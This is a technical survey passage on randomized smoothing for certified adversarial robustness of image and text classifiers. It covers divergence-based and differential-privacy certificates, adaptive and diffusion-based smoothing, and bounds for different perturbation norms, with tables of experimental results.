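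The designer first calculates an upper limit on the divergence between the noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of any permitted alteration of x. A computer then searches for the smallest lead the top label could have in the vote within that limit, varying the new probabilities of the top label, the runner-up and all other labels together. If this lead is positive, the prediction is certified. The search is a convex optimisation problem with only three unknowns, so it is easy to solve however large the network is. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) uses the same optimisation problem for attacks that include changes to the training data.

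The radius depends on the choice of divergence. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard choice, is the limit of the Rényi divergence as its order approaches 1. For Gaussian noise it equals r²/(2σ²). It must reach about 0.51 to move the votes from 0.9 and 0.1 to an even split, which gives a radius of 1.01σ. The best Rényi order gives 1.03σ.

A third choice, the hockey-stick divergence, sums the amount by which Q exceeds e^ε times P over the outcomes where it does. Requiring this divergence to be at most δ for all neighbours is exactly (ε, δ)-differential privacy. At ε = 0.82, this divergence alone gives the full radius of 1.28σ in this example, because the optimisation also requires the three probabilities to add up to 1. In general, the certificate is optimal if it uses the hockey-stick divergences for every ε, which together make up the privacy profile.

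According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), Dvijotham and colleagues used the optimal version, based on hockey-stick divergences, only for Gaussian noise because these divergences are difficult to estimate in general. For other distributions they used Rényi and Kullback-Leibler divergences, which are easier to calculate but can give smaller radii. Their framework accepts any noise distribution in principle, but each combination of noise and perturbation needs its own bound on the divergence. They tested the framework on several image tasks and one audio task, and reported better certificates or faster computation than earlier methods.

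A theorem that David Blackwell proved in the 1950s explains why a trade-off function loses no information, while a single divergence usually loses some. Blackwell showed that if one pair of distributions is at least as hard to tell apart as another at every false-positive rate, some random post-processing step turns the easier pair into the harder one. For a classifier, this means that any change in the votes that the Gaussian trade-off function permits could occur with some base classifier. A limit on one Rényi divergence also permits some changes that no base classifier could produce.

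### Whether randomized smoothing involves differential privacy

Cohen and colleagues were right to say that their proof does not involve differential privacy, since it uses no ε or δ. They also published it a few months before Dong and colleagues proposed f-differential privacy.

But their lower bound on the top label's probability is the same expression as G_μ(1 − p_A), and Balle and Wang's 2018 results gave every (ε, δ) pair needed to derive it. PixelDP's radius was therefore smaller because of how its proof used differential privacy, not because of a limit of differential privacy itself. Lyu and colleagues, including PixelDP's lead author, Mathias Lecuyer, describe randomized smoothing as PixelDP analysed with f-differential privacy.

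This reinterpretation does not certify any additional images when a defence adds Gaussian noise once. The radius was already the largest that the vote shares allow, and calculating G_μ uses the same Neyman-Pearson argument as Cohen and colleagues. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* calls the trade-off view mainly a reformulation, because a designer using a new type of noise still has to solve the same worst-case problem. Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that their derivation only re-proves a known result. They wanted the connection because differential privacy has rules for combining several noisy computations, including ones where each step depends on the results of the previous one.

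## What does privacy composition add when a defence works in several steps?

Privacy composition makes it possible to certify a defence that takes several noisy readings of an input and uses the earlier ones to decide how to take the later ones. The certificates described so far cover only defences that add one fixed kind of noise, once. A defence that adapts could do better, for example by locating the object in a photograph and adding less noise there. Lyu and colleagues certified adaptive defences using the composition rule for Gaussian differential privacy. Their defence was much more accurate than ordinary smoothing on images with a lot of irrelevant content, but only slightly better on ImageNet.

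### Why the noise level cannot simply depend on the image

The smoothed classifier may mislabel an image near the boundary between two labels unless the noise is small. An image far from any boundary could tolerate more noise and have a larger certified radius. Several groups therefore searched for the noise level σ that gives each test image the largest radius, and applied the usual formula with that σ. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) showed that the resulting certificates are invalid.

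The counterexample uses inputs with two coordinates. The base classifier returns label 1 within a distance of 1 from the origin and label 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), almost every noisy copy gets label 0, and adding more noise keeps increasing the certified radius. With σ = 20, the formula gives a radius of about 77. The origin is 50 away, so the certificate implies that it also gets label 0. But at the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 keeps σ small because less noise gives a larger radius there, and the prediction is label 1.

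A classifier that used σ = 20 everywhere would return label 0 at the origin. The certificate fails because its proof assumes the same noise at both points, but the actual classifier uses a different σ at each.

When an image has many pixels, even a small difference in σ can invalidate a certificate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise has a 2-norm of about 27.7 when σ = 0.5 and about 24.9 when σ = 0.45. At σ = 0.5, the norm varies by only about 0.35 from draw to draw. A base classifier could return one label for noisy copies more than 26.3 from the image and another for closer copies. Changing σ from 0.5 to 0.45 would then switch nearly all the votes, even if the image stayed the same.

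Súkeník and colleagues calculated that if p_A is 0.999, no certificate can cover a neighbouring input whose noise level σ is less than 95.3 percent of the original input's on CIFAR-10, or 99.4 percent on ImageNet. These limits apply however close the two inputs are, and a useful radius requires the noise levels to be even closer.

The same researchers proposed a valid method in which the noise level σ changes very slowly from one input to the next, typically by no more than 1 or 2 percent per unit of distance. The certificate assumes the worst noise level that this limit allows at each distance. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, their method certified more images than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, but generally fewer at 0.5. It did not significantly change ordinary accuracy, and numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*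 (2022) found no notable improvement in certified accuracy.

Alfarra and colleagues, who had developed one of the invalid methods, tried to repair it by storing every certified image and giving later inputs within its radius the same label. The predictions then depend on the order in which images arrive, so two devices with different histories can label the same image differently. Súkeník and colleagues also point out that the guarantee now comes from the stored labels rather than the smoothing formula. An operator could just as well assign a radius of 4 or 5 to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which are far enough apart that these regions would probably not overlap.

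### How the privacy costs of several readings combine

The invalid methods choose σ by examining the clean image, and their certificates do not account for how an attacker could influence that choice. A defence can instead base its choices on a noisy reading of the image and calculate the privacy loss from that reading.

Suppose the first step satisfies μ₁-Gaussian differential privacy. The second step may use both the input and the first step's output, but must satisfy μ₂-Gaussian differential privacy whatever that output was. Dong and colleagues proved that the two outputs together satisfy the definition with

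μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²).

The rule follows Pythagoras' theorem. For each step, μ is the distance between the centres of the noise for two neighbouring inputs, measured in standard deviations. Two independent readings form a point in a plane, and the distance between the two possible centres is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides μ₁ and μ₂. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) extends composition, including the Gaussian case, to general definitions of neighbouring inputs.

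For a perturbation with a 2-norm of r, a reading with noise σᵢ has μᵢ = r/σᵢ. Lyu and colleagues combined this with the certificate for a single step to obtain the radius for k steps:

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²)).

One reading with σ = 0.5 has μ = 2r. Two readings with σ ≈ 0.71 have μ ≈ 1.41r each, which also combine to 2r. If p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64 in both cases. If the two values of μ were added instead, the radius for two readings would fall to about 0.45.

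Averaging two independent readings with σ ≈ 0.71 also gives a single reading with σ = 0.5. Splitting one reading into two therefore loses nothing, but it helps only if the second reading measures something more useful than the whole image again. The noise in the second step can depend on the first result, provided the step's sensitivity changes in the same proportion, which keeps μ₂ fixed.

### Adaptive Randomized Smoothing

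Lyu and colleagues used this freedom against ∞-norm attacks. A 2-norm certificate shrinks by a factor of √d when converted to the ∞-norm, where d is the number of values in the image. For a 64 by 64 colour image, a 2-norm radius of 0.64 becomes an ∞-norm radius of about 0.0058, or 1.5 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. Pixels that are irrelevant to the classification still add to d and so reduce the radius.

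Adaptive Randomized Smoothing reduces this penalty in four steps:

1. The defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the whole image.
2. A small network converts the noisy image into a mask w, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1.
3. The defence multiplies the original image by the mask and adds new noise with standard deviation σ₂‖w‖₂/√d.
4. It averages the two noisy images, choosing the weights for each pixel to minimise the remaining noise, and passes the result to a classifier.

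The operator repeats all four steps many times with new noise and counts the votes, as in ordinary smoothing. The mask depends only on the first noisy image, so the post-processing rule covers any influence the attacker has over it. The noise in the third step can shrink because an attacker who changes every value by at most r can move the masked image by at most r‖w‖₂. Therefore, μ₂ is r√d/σ₂ for every mask.

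Suppose the relevant object fills a quarter of the image, and the mask is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. To match ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5, the defence can set both σ₁ and σ₂ to about 0.71. The noise in the second reading is then 0.35, and averaging the two readings reduces it to about 0.32 on the object, compared with 0.5 under ordinary smoothing. The background keeps noise of 0.71, which does little harm if the background is irrelevant.

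This method doesn't help against 2-norm attacks. The attacker could concentrate the entire allowed perturbation on pixels that the mask keeps, so the sensitivity would stay the same and the noise could not be reduced.

### What the mask gained in experiments

Lyu and colleagues first tested the defence on a task designed to reward it. They placed CIFAR-10 images, which measure 32 by 32 pixels, at random positions along the edges of larger background photographs. They compared it with four alternatives:

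- ordinary smoothing, as developed by Cohen and colleagues
- a fixed mask learned in training
- UniCR, which learns the shape of the noise distribution
- the slowly varying noise of Súkeník and colleagues

The table shows ordinary accuracy in percent at σ = 1.0, averaged over three training runs.

| Image width in pixels | Ordinary smoothing | Fixed mask | UniCR | Slowly varying noise | Adaptive Randomized Smoothing |
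|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 48.0 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| 48 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 44.3 | 34.1 | 47.6 |
| 64 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 26.5 | 50.4 |
| 96 | 33.8 | 36.9 | 41.3 | 10.4 | 56.3 |

On the largest images, the adaptive defence was 15 points more accurate than the best alternative. The 10.4 percent for slowly varying noise is no better than guessing, because of a training failure that Lyu and colleagues could not fix by tuning. Since σ stays at 1.0 while √d triples, the same vote shares certify only a third as much change per pixel at a width of 96 as at 32, so the adaptive defence's rising accuracy does not mean that larger backgrounds make the task easier.

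These results come from only 200 test images, so differences of one or two points mean little. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for a width of 64 and σ = 0.5. The main results report 69.9 percent for the adaptive defence, almost 7 points ahead of the best alternative, while the appendix reports 65.4 percent and a lead of 1.4 points.

Without added backgrounds, the fixed mask was slightly more accurate at σ = 0.25 and 0.5. On all 10,000 original CIFAR-10 test images, the adaptive defence was 0.5 to 1.8 points more accurate than carefully tuned ordinary smoothing.

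The second task was to decide whether the mouth was slightly open in photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Lyu and colleagues cropped the photographs at random so that the mouth's position varied. At σ = 0.5, the adaptive defence increased ordinary accuracy from 91.0 to 94.3 percent. Certified accuracy at an ∞-norm radius of 0.004, about one brightness step, rose from 45.0 to 79.3 percent. After training, the fixed mask kept almost the whole image because no single region always contained the mouth.

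The gains on unmodified ImageNet photographs were much smaller. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.001 rose from 48.9 to 50.5 percent, and at σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at 0.005 rose from 21.7 to 23.1 percent. At σ = 0.25, ordinary accuracy fell from 66.5 to 65.7 percent.

CERTIFY abstains when no label has a provable majority, which may hide part of the improvement on ImageNet. If an image counts as correct whenever the right label has the most votes, accuracy at σ = 1.0 rises from 47.9 to 53.8 percent. Estimating the runner-up's share of the votes separately could make some of these predictions certifiable.

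### Does the first reading repay its cost?

With an equal split, half of the noise budget, measured by μ², goes to the first reading. If the mask keeps a fraction q of the pixels and removes the rest, the noise on the remaining pixels is

σ√(2q/(1 + q)),

where σ is the noise level of ordinary smoothing with the same certificate. If q = 1, the noise is simply σ. A mask that removes nothing therefore wastes none of the budget, because averaging recovers the information from the first reading.

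Finding the object uses part of the privacy budget. If the object's position were known in advance, the defence could use the whole budget for the second reading, and the noise would be only σ√q. For an object that fills a quarter of the image, with σ = 0.5, this would be 0.25 instead of 0.32. If the mask removes part of the object by mistake, that part keeps noise of √2σ, about 41 percent more than under ordinary smoothing.

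The first reading is clearly worth the extra computation when the relevant region is small and its position varies, as in the CelebA task. On ordinary photographs, it improves certified accuracy by at most one or two percentage points, and certification takes about twice as long. Lyu and colleagues needed 26 seconds to certify a 32 by 32 image, compared with 12 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

### Privacy filters

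Adaptive Randomized Smoothing fixes μ₁ and μ₂ in advance. A more flexible defence might set how much of its budget each step uses as it runs. The composition rule of Dong and colleagues does not cover this case, but a privacy filter does. The filter keeps a running total of the μᵢ² used so far and blocks any step that would push the total above a fixed limit μ₀².

*Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Smith and Thakurta, 2022) proved that all the permitted steps together satisfy μ₀-Gaussian differential privacy. Koskela and colleagues proved the same result independently. Choosing the budgets along the way therefore does not weaken the privacy guarantee compared with fixing them in advance.

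The proof by Smith and Thakurta shows that a single noisy reading is enough to generate the results of every step. Let μ₀ = 1, and let the reading W be normal with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for one input and 1 for its neighbour. If the first step has μ₁ = 0.6, its result can be 0.6W + U, where U is independent noise with variance 0.64. If the second step then has μ₂ = 0.8, its result can be 0.8W − 0.75U. Both results have the right mean and a variance of 1, and they are independent of each other, just as two separate readings would be.

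The first result does not depend on μ₂, so the defence can choose μ₂ after obtaining that result. By the post-processing rule, an observer who sees both results learns no more than they would from W. In this example, 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the budget is used up and the filter allows no further readings.

### Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies a privacy filter to a diffusion model, a network that turns pure noise into a realistic image through many small denoising steps. Earlier defences add noise to the input once and use a diffusion model to remove it before classification. This method instead starts from pure noise and uses the input to guide the denoising.

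At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished image x̂ from its current noisy state. The defence then moves this prediction towards the actual input x by replacing it with

(1 − s)x̂ + sx,

where the guidance scale s was 0.8 or 0.9 in the experiments. It mixes the result with the current state and adds new noise, as diffusion models normally do. This noise makes each guided step a Gaussian private mechanism. If the attacker changes pixel i by rᵢ, the result at step t moves by at most s·c_t·rᵢ, where c_t is a known constant for that step. With new noise of standard deviation σ_{t,i}, the step costs

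μ_{t,i}² = (s·c_t·rᵢ / σ_{t,i})².

The diffusion model sets σ_{t,i} from the current state, so the privacy losses aren't known in advance. The filter therefore gives each pixel a budget of 1/σ² and subtracts (s·c_t/σ_{t,i})² after each guided step. Once the budget runs out, the remaining steps no longer use the input, so they add no privacy loss. For a perturbation of 2-norm r, the losses over all pixels combine to at most μ = r/σ, which gives the usual randomized smoothing radius.

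The paper's algorithm listing sets the starting budget to 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². At σ = 2, an implementation that followed the listing would use twice the permitted budget and overstate its radii by about 41 percent.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested the defence on 250 ImageNet images with 20 denoising steps. They compared it with Carlini and colleagues' single-step denoising method and with DensePure, which uses several unguided steps. In the five-vote versions, each noisy reading produces five denoised images, whose majority label counts as one vote. The table shows the percentage of images for which the correct label provably had more than half of the votes.

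| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step denoising | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, one vote | 57.6 | 40.0 | 25.6 |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive, one vote | 58.8 | 40.8 | 27.6 |
| Adaptive, five votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |
| Adaptive, no unguided steps | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |

The last version replaces the remaining steps with a single denoising step once the budget runs out. At σ = 1.5, it certified 16 more images than single-step denoising, a gain of 6.4 percentage points. Shpilevskiy and colleagues attribute this to the image being less noisy when guidance stops. However, the image then consists partly of the model's own predictions, so denoising may turn a blurry dog into a detailed cat. At σ = 1.0, where single-step denoising already works well, guidance brought no gain.

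The benefit of guidance is less clear in the comparison with DensePure. When both defences used five votes, the adaptive defence certified three more images than DensePure at σ = 1.5, two more at σ = 2.0 and three fewer at σ = 1.0. Such small differences could easily be due to chance, especially since the researchers had tuned the adaptive defence's settings at two of these noise levels.

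## Which changes to an input can be certified besides small Euclidean ones?

Noise-based defences can also certify changes with a small 1-norm, arbitrary changes to a few pixels or words (a small 0-norm) and, less successfully, small changes to every pixel at once (a small ∞-norm). The noise has to suit the kind of change. Laplace and uniform noise suit the 1-norm, and random replacement or deletion suits the 0-norm. For the ∞-norm, designers usually keep Gaussian noise and divide the certified 2-norm radius by √d, where d is the number of values in the input. Several impossibility results suggest that other noise cannot do much better.

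### Laplace noise and the 1-norm

Laplace noise of scale b satisfies (ε, 0)-differential privacy with ε = r/b for any perturbation whose 1-norm is r. The robustness condition of Lecuyer and colleagues then gives the Laplace radius described earlier, which in terms of b is

R = (b/2) · ln(p_A/p_B).

For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this is about 1.10b.

The same privacy guarantee gives a larger radius when applied to the event "not the top label". This event has probability 1 − p_A on the original input, so its probability on the altered input is at most e^(r/b)·(1 − p_A). The top label therefore keeps more than half of the votes as long as

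r < b · ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))),

or about 1.61b for p_A = 0.9. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reaches the same lower bound on the top label's probability by solving an optimisation problem.

No larger radius follows from p_A alone. Suppose the base classifier depends on only one pixel and rejects the top label whenever the noise on that pixel exceeds 1.61b, which happens in 10 percent of runs. An attacker who raises the pixel by r multiplies the rejection rate by exactly e^(r/b), so the rate reaches one half at r = 1.61b. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* proves more generally that the exact 1-norm radius is the value that the noise on a single pixel stays below with probability p_A. This holds for a broad class of noise that is independent across pixels, including Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise. For Laplace noise, the radius matches a bound that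 Teng, Lee and Yuan published in 2019. Ordinary (ε, 0)-differential privacy is therefore enough to derive the exact radius for Laplace noise, whereas Gaussian noise required the full trade-off curve.

PixelDP's condition is still useful when many labels share the remaining votes. If p_A = 0.5 and p_B = 0.05, the new formula gives a radius of zero and PixelDP's gives 1.15b. Both radii are valid, so an operator can use the larger.

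*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares the two certificates on CIFAR-10, using networks trained with noise. At a 1-norm radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 55.7 percent with the certificate of Lecuyer and colleagues and 60.4 percent with that of Teng and colleagues. At a radius of 1.0, the accuracies were 33.2 and 38.8 percent. At 2.0, the Lecuyer certificate gave a slightly higher accuracy, 17.0 percent against 16.3, so the two sets of figures were probably not computed from the same votes.

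### Uniform noise does better in practice

Uniform noise adds to each pixel a random value between −γ and γ. If an attacker shifts one pixel by r, the old and new ranges of noisy values overlap except for a fraction r/(2γ) of each. The probability of any outcome can therefore change by at most r/(2γ), and spreading the same 1-norm over several pixels does not raise this limit. Uniform noise thus satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy with δ = r/(2γ), while Laplace noise satisfies (ε, 0)-differential privacy. With ε = 0, PixelDP's condition becomes p_A > p_B + 2δ, and the certified radius in the 1-norm is γ(p_A − p_B).

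Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the two-label version of this radius and considered it inadequate because it can never exceed γ. The radius from Laplace noise has no such limit, but which radius is larger depends on how consistently the base classifier votes. The table gives the exact 1-norm radius as a multiple of the noise's standard deviation σ, assuming that all votes not cast for the top label go to the runner-up.

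| p_A | Laplace | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 2.77 | 2.33 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 4.39 | 3.09 | 1.73 |

Comparing noise types at equal σ is reasonable because Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, found on CIFAR-10 that the shape of the noise had almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy at a fixed σ. Laplace noise is best only for very confident predictions. To get a large radius, a designer can instead increase σ and accept less consistent votes, in which case uniform noise is better.

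The experiments in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* agree with this. The table shows certified accuracy in percent, using 100,000 runs per image and the best noise level at each radius. Some of the networks also used the stability training of Li and colleagues.

| Dataset and noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 25 |
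| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70 | 60 | 47 | 28 |

The same work explains the result geometrically. Uniform noise fills a cube around the image, and changing one pixel slides the cube parallel to one of its edges. Among shapes of equal volume, the cube loses the least overlap with its original position under the worst small 1-norm shift. For 2-norm attacks the best shape is a sphere, which matches the contours of Gaussian noise. The optimality theorem covers only predictions with p_A just above one half, but other noise distributions with cubic contours did about as well as uniform noise in the 1-norm experiments.

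These radii don't account for the limits on pixel values. If b = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the Laplace radius is based on a worst case in which an attacker changes one pixel by 1.61, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) derives formulas that exclude such attacks, since an operator can detect an out-of-range image immediately. These formulas give significantly larger 1-norm certificates for the same classifier and noise.

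### A few values changed arbitrarily

A 0-norm attacker may change a few values by any amount. Additive noise can certify such changes only indirectly, through the 2-norm. If every value lies between 0 and 1, changing k of them moves the input by at most √k in the 2-norm, so a Gaussian certificate with a radius above √k covers the change. Certifying a change to even one value this way requires a radius above 1.

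Lee and colleagues' defence instead keeps each value with probability α and otherwise replaces it with one of the K other possible values, chosen at random, so each replacement has probability β = (1 − α)/K. Privacy researchers call this randomised response, an old technique for surveys on sensitive subjects in which respondents sometimes give a random answer.

Each value corresponds to a record in ordinary differential privacy. If α is larger than β, changing one value alters the probability of any noisy image by a factor of at most α/β. The mechanism therefore satisfies (ln(α/β), 0)-differential privacy for one change and, by group privacy, (r·ln(α/β), 0) for r changes.

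For black and white pixels with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the factor α/β is 4. Bounding the probability of "not the top label" then certifies one changed pixel if 4(1 − p_A) < 0.5, which means p_A > 0.875. Certifying two changed pixels requires p_A > 0.969, and certifying three requires p_A > 0.992.

Group privacy becomes too pessimistic at four pixels, where it requires 0.998 although 0.993 is enough. Lee and colleagues avoided this loss by calculating the worst case exactly:

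1. They grouped all possible noisy images by the ratio of their probabilities under the original and the altered input.
2. They assigned the top label to the groups with the highest ratios until these groups had a total probability of p_A under the original.
3. They added up the probability of the same groups under the altered input.

The result depends on how many values change but not on which ones, so the same calculation works for every image and every network. For MNIST it takes less than a second for each α. For ImageNet it takes about four days for each combination of α and r, because the probabilities are so small that the calculation requires exact arithmetic with very large integers.

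The table compares the certified accuracy, in percent, of replacement and Gaussian noise. The MNIST images contained only black and white pixels. On ImageNet, each change affects one of a pixel's three colour values.

| Dataset and noise | 1 change | 2 changes | 4 changes | 7 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, replacement | 92.1 | 77.4 | 52.4 | 9.7 |
| MNIST, Gaussian | 88.4 | 70.1 | 25.2 | 0.0 |
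| ImageNet, replacement | 53.8 | 39.4 | 27.4 | 17.6 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian | 37.2 | 29.2 | 19.4 | 13.8 |

Replacement was better throughout, but seven changed values out of 150,528 is far fewer than a sticker on a stop sign would alter. On MNIST, Lee and colleagues also tried every possible change of one or two pixels, and found a true robust accuracy of 95.4 percent for one and 92.6 percent for two. The certified accuracy was close to the true figure for one pixel but 15 points below it for two, because the certificate has to hold for any base classifier with the same votes.

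Randomly deleting most of an input's values makes it possible to certify changes to a few of them. Suppose the base classifier sees only 40 randomly chosen pixels of a 784-pixel MNIST image. If an attacker changes eight pixels, all eight stay hidden in about 66 percent of runs, so the attack cannot affect the votes from those runs. The mechanism satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy with δ ≈ 0.34, so any p_A above about 0.84 gives a certificate. This is essentially Canonne's algorithm that publishes a random fraction of a database's records, which protects privacy poorly but is workable as a defence against adversarial examples.

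### Small changes to every pixel

An ∞-norm attacker may change every input value by a small amount. For an input with d values, a 2-norm radius of R guarantees an ∞-norm radius of only R/√d. On MNIST, √d is 28, so PixelDP would need a 2-norm radius of 2.8 to cover an ∞-norm bound of 0.1. On SVHN, Wong and Kolter's method certified 59.3 percent accuracy at an ∞-norm radius of 0.01. PixelDP would need a 2-norm radius of about 0.56 to match that, but it reached a similar certified accuracy only at a 2-norm radius of 0.1.

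For a 224 by 224 colour image, the 2-norm of a change can be up to about 388 times its ∞-norm. Researchers often test ∞-norm attacks that change each value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, such an attack can have a 2-norm of about 12.2, and certifying against it with Gaussian noise at p_A = 0.9 would require a standard deviation of about 9.5. The best ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues reached only 12 percent certified accuracy at a 2-norm of 3.0, which is equivalent to changing every value by about two brightness steps.

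Changing the shape of the noise does not remove this problem. Kumar and colleagues considered noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels, symmetric and continuous, with standard deviation σ. If p_A is at least one half, the largest ∞-norm radius that holds for every base classifier is at most

(σ/(2√2·√d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is about 2.24σ/√d. Gaussian noise achieves 1.28σ/√d, so no other noise of this type can double that.

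The proof uses a base classifier that adds up the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, so its standard deviation there is only σ√d. An attacker who raises every pixel by r shifts the sum by rd, which exceeds that standard deviation once r is larger than roughly σ/√d.

This limit is loose for very confident predictions, allowing about seven times the Gaussian radius at p_A = 0.999. Kumar and colleagues proved a tighter limit, about 3.4 times the Gaussian radius, for a family that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise. Uniform noise, which is best for the 1-norm, is much worse than Gaussian noise for the ∞-norm because its radius shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d. On a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.9, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives uniform noise an ∞-norm radius about 40 times smaller than that of Gaussian noise with the same σ.

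### How far the dimension barrier extends

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, removed the assumption that the noise is independent across pixels. They required the noise to protect every possible base classifier against ∞-norm changes of size r whenever the top label leads by more than a margin m. Such noise must satisfy (0, m)-differential privacy for these changes. They proved that the variance of at least 99 percent of the pixels' noise must then be at least proportional to

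r²d(1 − m)/m².

For a fixed radius and margin, the standard deviation has to grow with √d.

Blum and colleagues show that there are at least d/2 perpendicular directions in which an attacker can move the image by a 2-norm of r√d. The noise has to hide a shift of that length in each direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared noise in these directions adds up, so the average variance per pixel is proportional to r²d. They conclude that dividing a Gaussian 2-norm radius by √d is almost optimal.

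The theorem gives a much better estimate of how fast the required noise grows than of how much noise is needed. For an attack of 8 brightness steps on a 224 by 224 image and a margin of 0.8, its explicit bound requires an average standard deviation of only about 0.24, compared with 9.5 for Gaussian noise.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* gives the broadest result, which also covers noise that varies arbitrarily from one input to another. It makes two assumptions about a smoothing method for binary classification:

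- Any label with a vote share of at least 1/2 + s must keep at least half of the votes after every change smaller than the radius.
- For any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more, some base classifier must have vote shares that differ by at least ℓ, so that the noise does not make the inputs indistinguishable.

If s is small enough relative to ℓ, the ∞-norm radius is at most a constant divided by √d, and the 1-norm and 2-norm radii cannot grow with d.

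The work describes the assumption about distinguishable inputs as very mild, but under the ∞-norm it applies even to two images that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, which a useful image classifier need not tell apart. Larger images can also tolerate more noise. If a designer doubles an image's width and height by copying pixels, both √d and the tolerable σ double, and the ∞-norm radius stays the same. A sharper photograph therefore need not have a smaller certificate, even though the barrier prevents a designer from avoiding the √d conversion by choosing a better noise distribution.

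The barrier applies to certificates that use only the vote shares. Wong and Kolter's method analyses the network's layers, so the barrier does not apply to it. A noise-based method could also measure more about the base classifier than its vote shares. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* mentions one such procedure by Dvijotham and colleagues, but it is about 100 times slower than methods that use only p_A. Adaptive Randomized Smoothing uses masks to reduce the noise on relevant pixels, but its radius still contains the factor 1/√d.

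### Words and other discrete inputs

Text has no natural equivalent of adding a little noise to each pixel, so a designer must first decide which sentences count as neighbours. Lecuyer and colleagues suggested representing a text by its word frequencies. Replacing one word lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, a 1-norm change of 2. With p_A = 0.9, adding Laplace noise of scale b to the counts can certify the prediction against one replaced word if b is above about 1.24. However, word counts ignore word order.

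Lee and colleagues note that their replacement method works for any fixed-length sequence whose elements come from a finite set. For sentences, two inputs are neighbours if they differ in one word. With a large vocabulary, a random replacement almost never reproduces the attacker's word, so the mechanism behaves much like deletion. If the defence keeps each word with probability 0.2, changing three words can shift the vote shares by at most about 0.49. The certificate then needs p_A above 0.99, so the classifier would have to give the same answer almost every time, even with four out of five words random.

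Replacing words with similar ones preserves more of the meaning. The exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy, does this by giving likelier replacements a higher probability. Let D(x, w) be a distance between the meanings of words x and w. The mechanism replaces x with w with probability proportional to

e^(−ε·D(x, w)/2).

If an attacker substitutes x′ for x, the triangle inequality limits the change in this expression to a factor of e^(ε·D(x, x′)/2). The normalizing sum can change by the same factor, so each probability changes by a factor of at most e^(ε·D(x, x′)). If the attacker alters several words, the distances add up. The prediction is safe if ε times the total distance is less than ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))), which is about 1.61 for p_A = 0.9. With ε = 0.5, the certificate then covers three substitutions at a distance of 1 each.

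The noise is again considerable. If 100 other words lie at a distance of 2, the mechanism keeps the original word less than 2 percent of the time. Shorter lists of synonyms would keep the text more readable, but the attacker's word may have a different list from the original word's. Some replacements would then be possible for only one of the two words, so the privacy guarantee would not hold for any finite ε.

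For other discrete inputs, the designer can use more knowledge of the classifier. Lee and colleagues predicted a biochemical property of molecules from 1,024 yes-or-no features, using a decision tree that consults each feature at most once. This restriction let them calculate the exact worst case for the smoothed tree. On average, the exact limit on the predicted probability differed from the general limit, which treats the tree as a black box, by 0.36 for one changed feature and 0.40 for two. The general limit alone would therefore have missed much of the tree's robustness.

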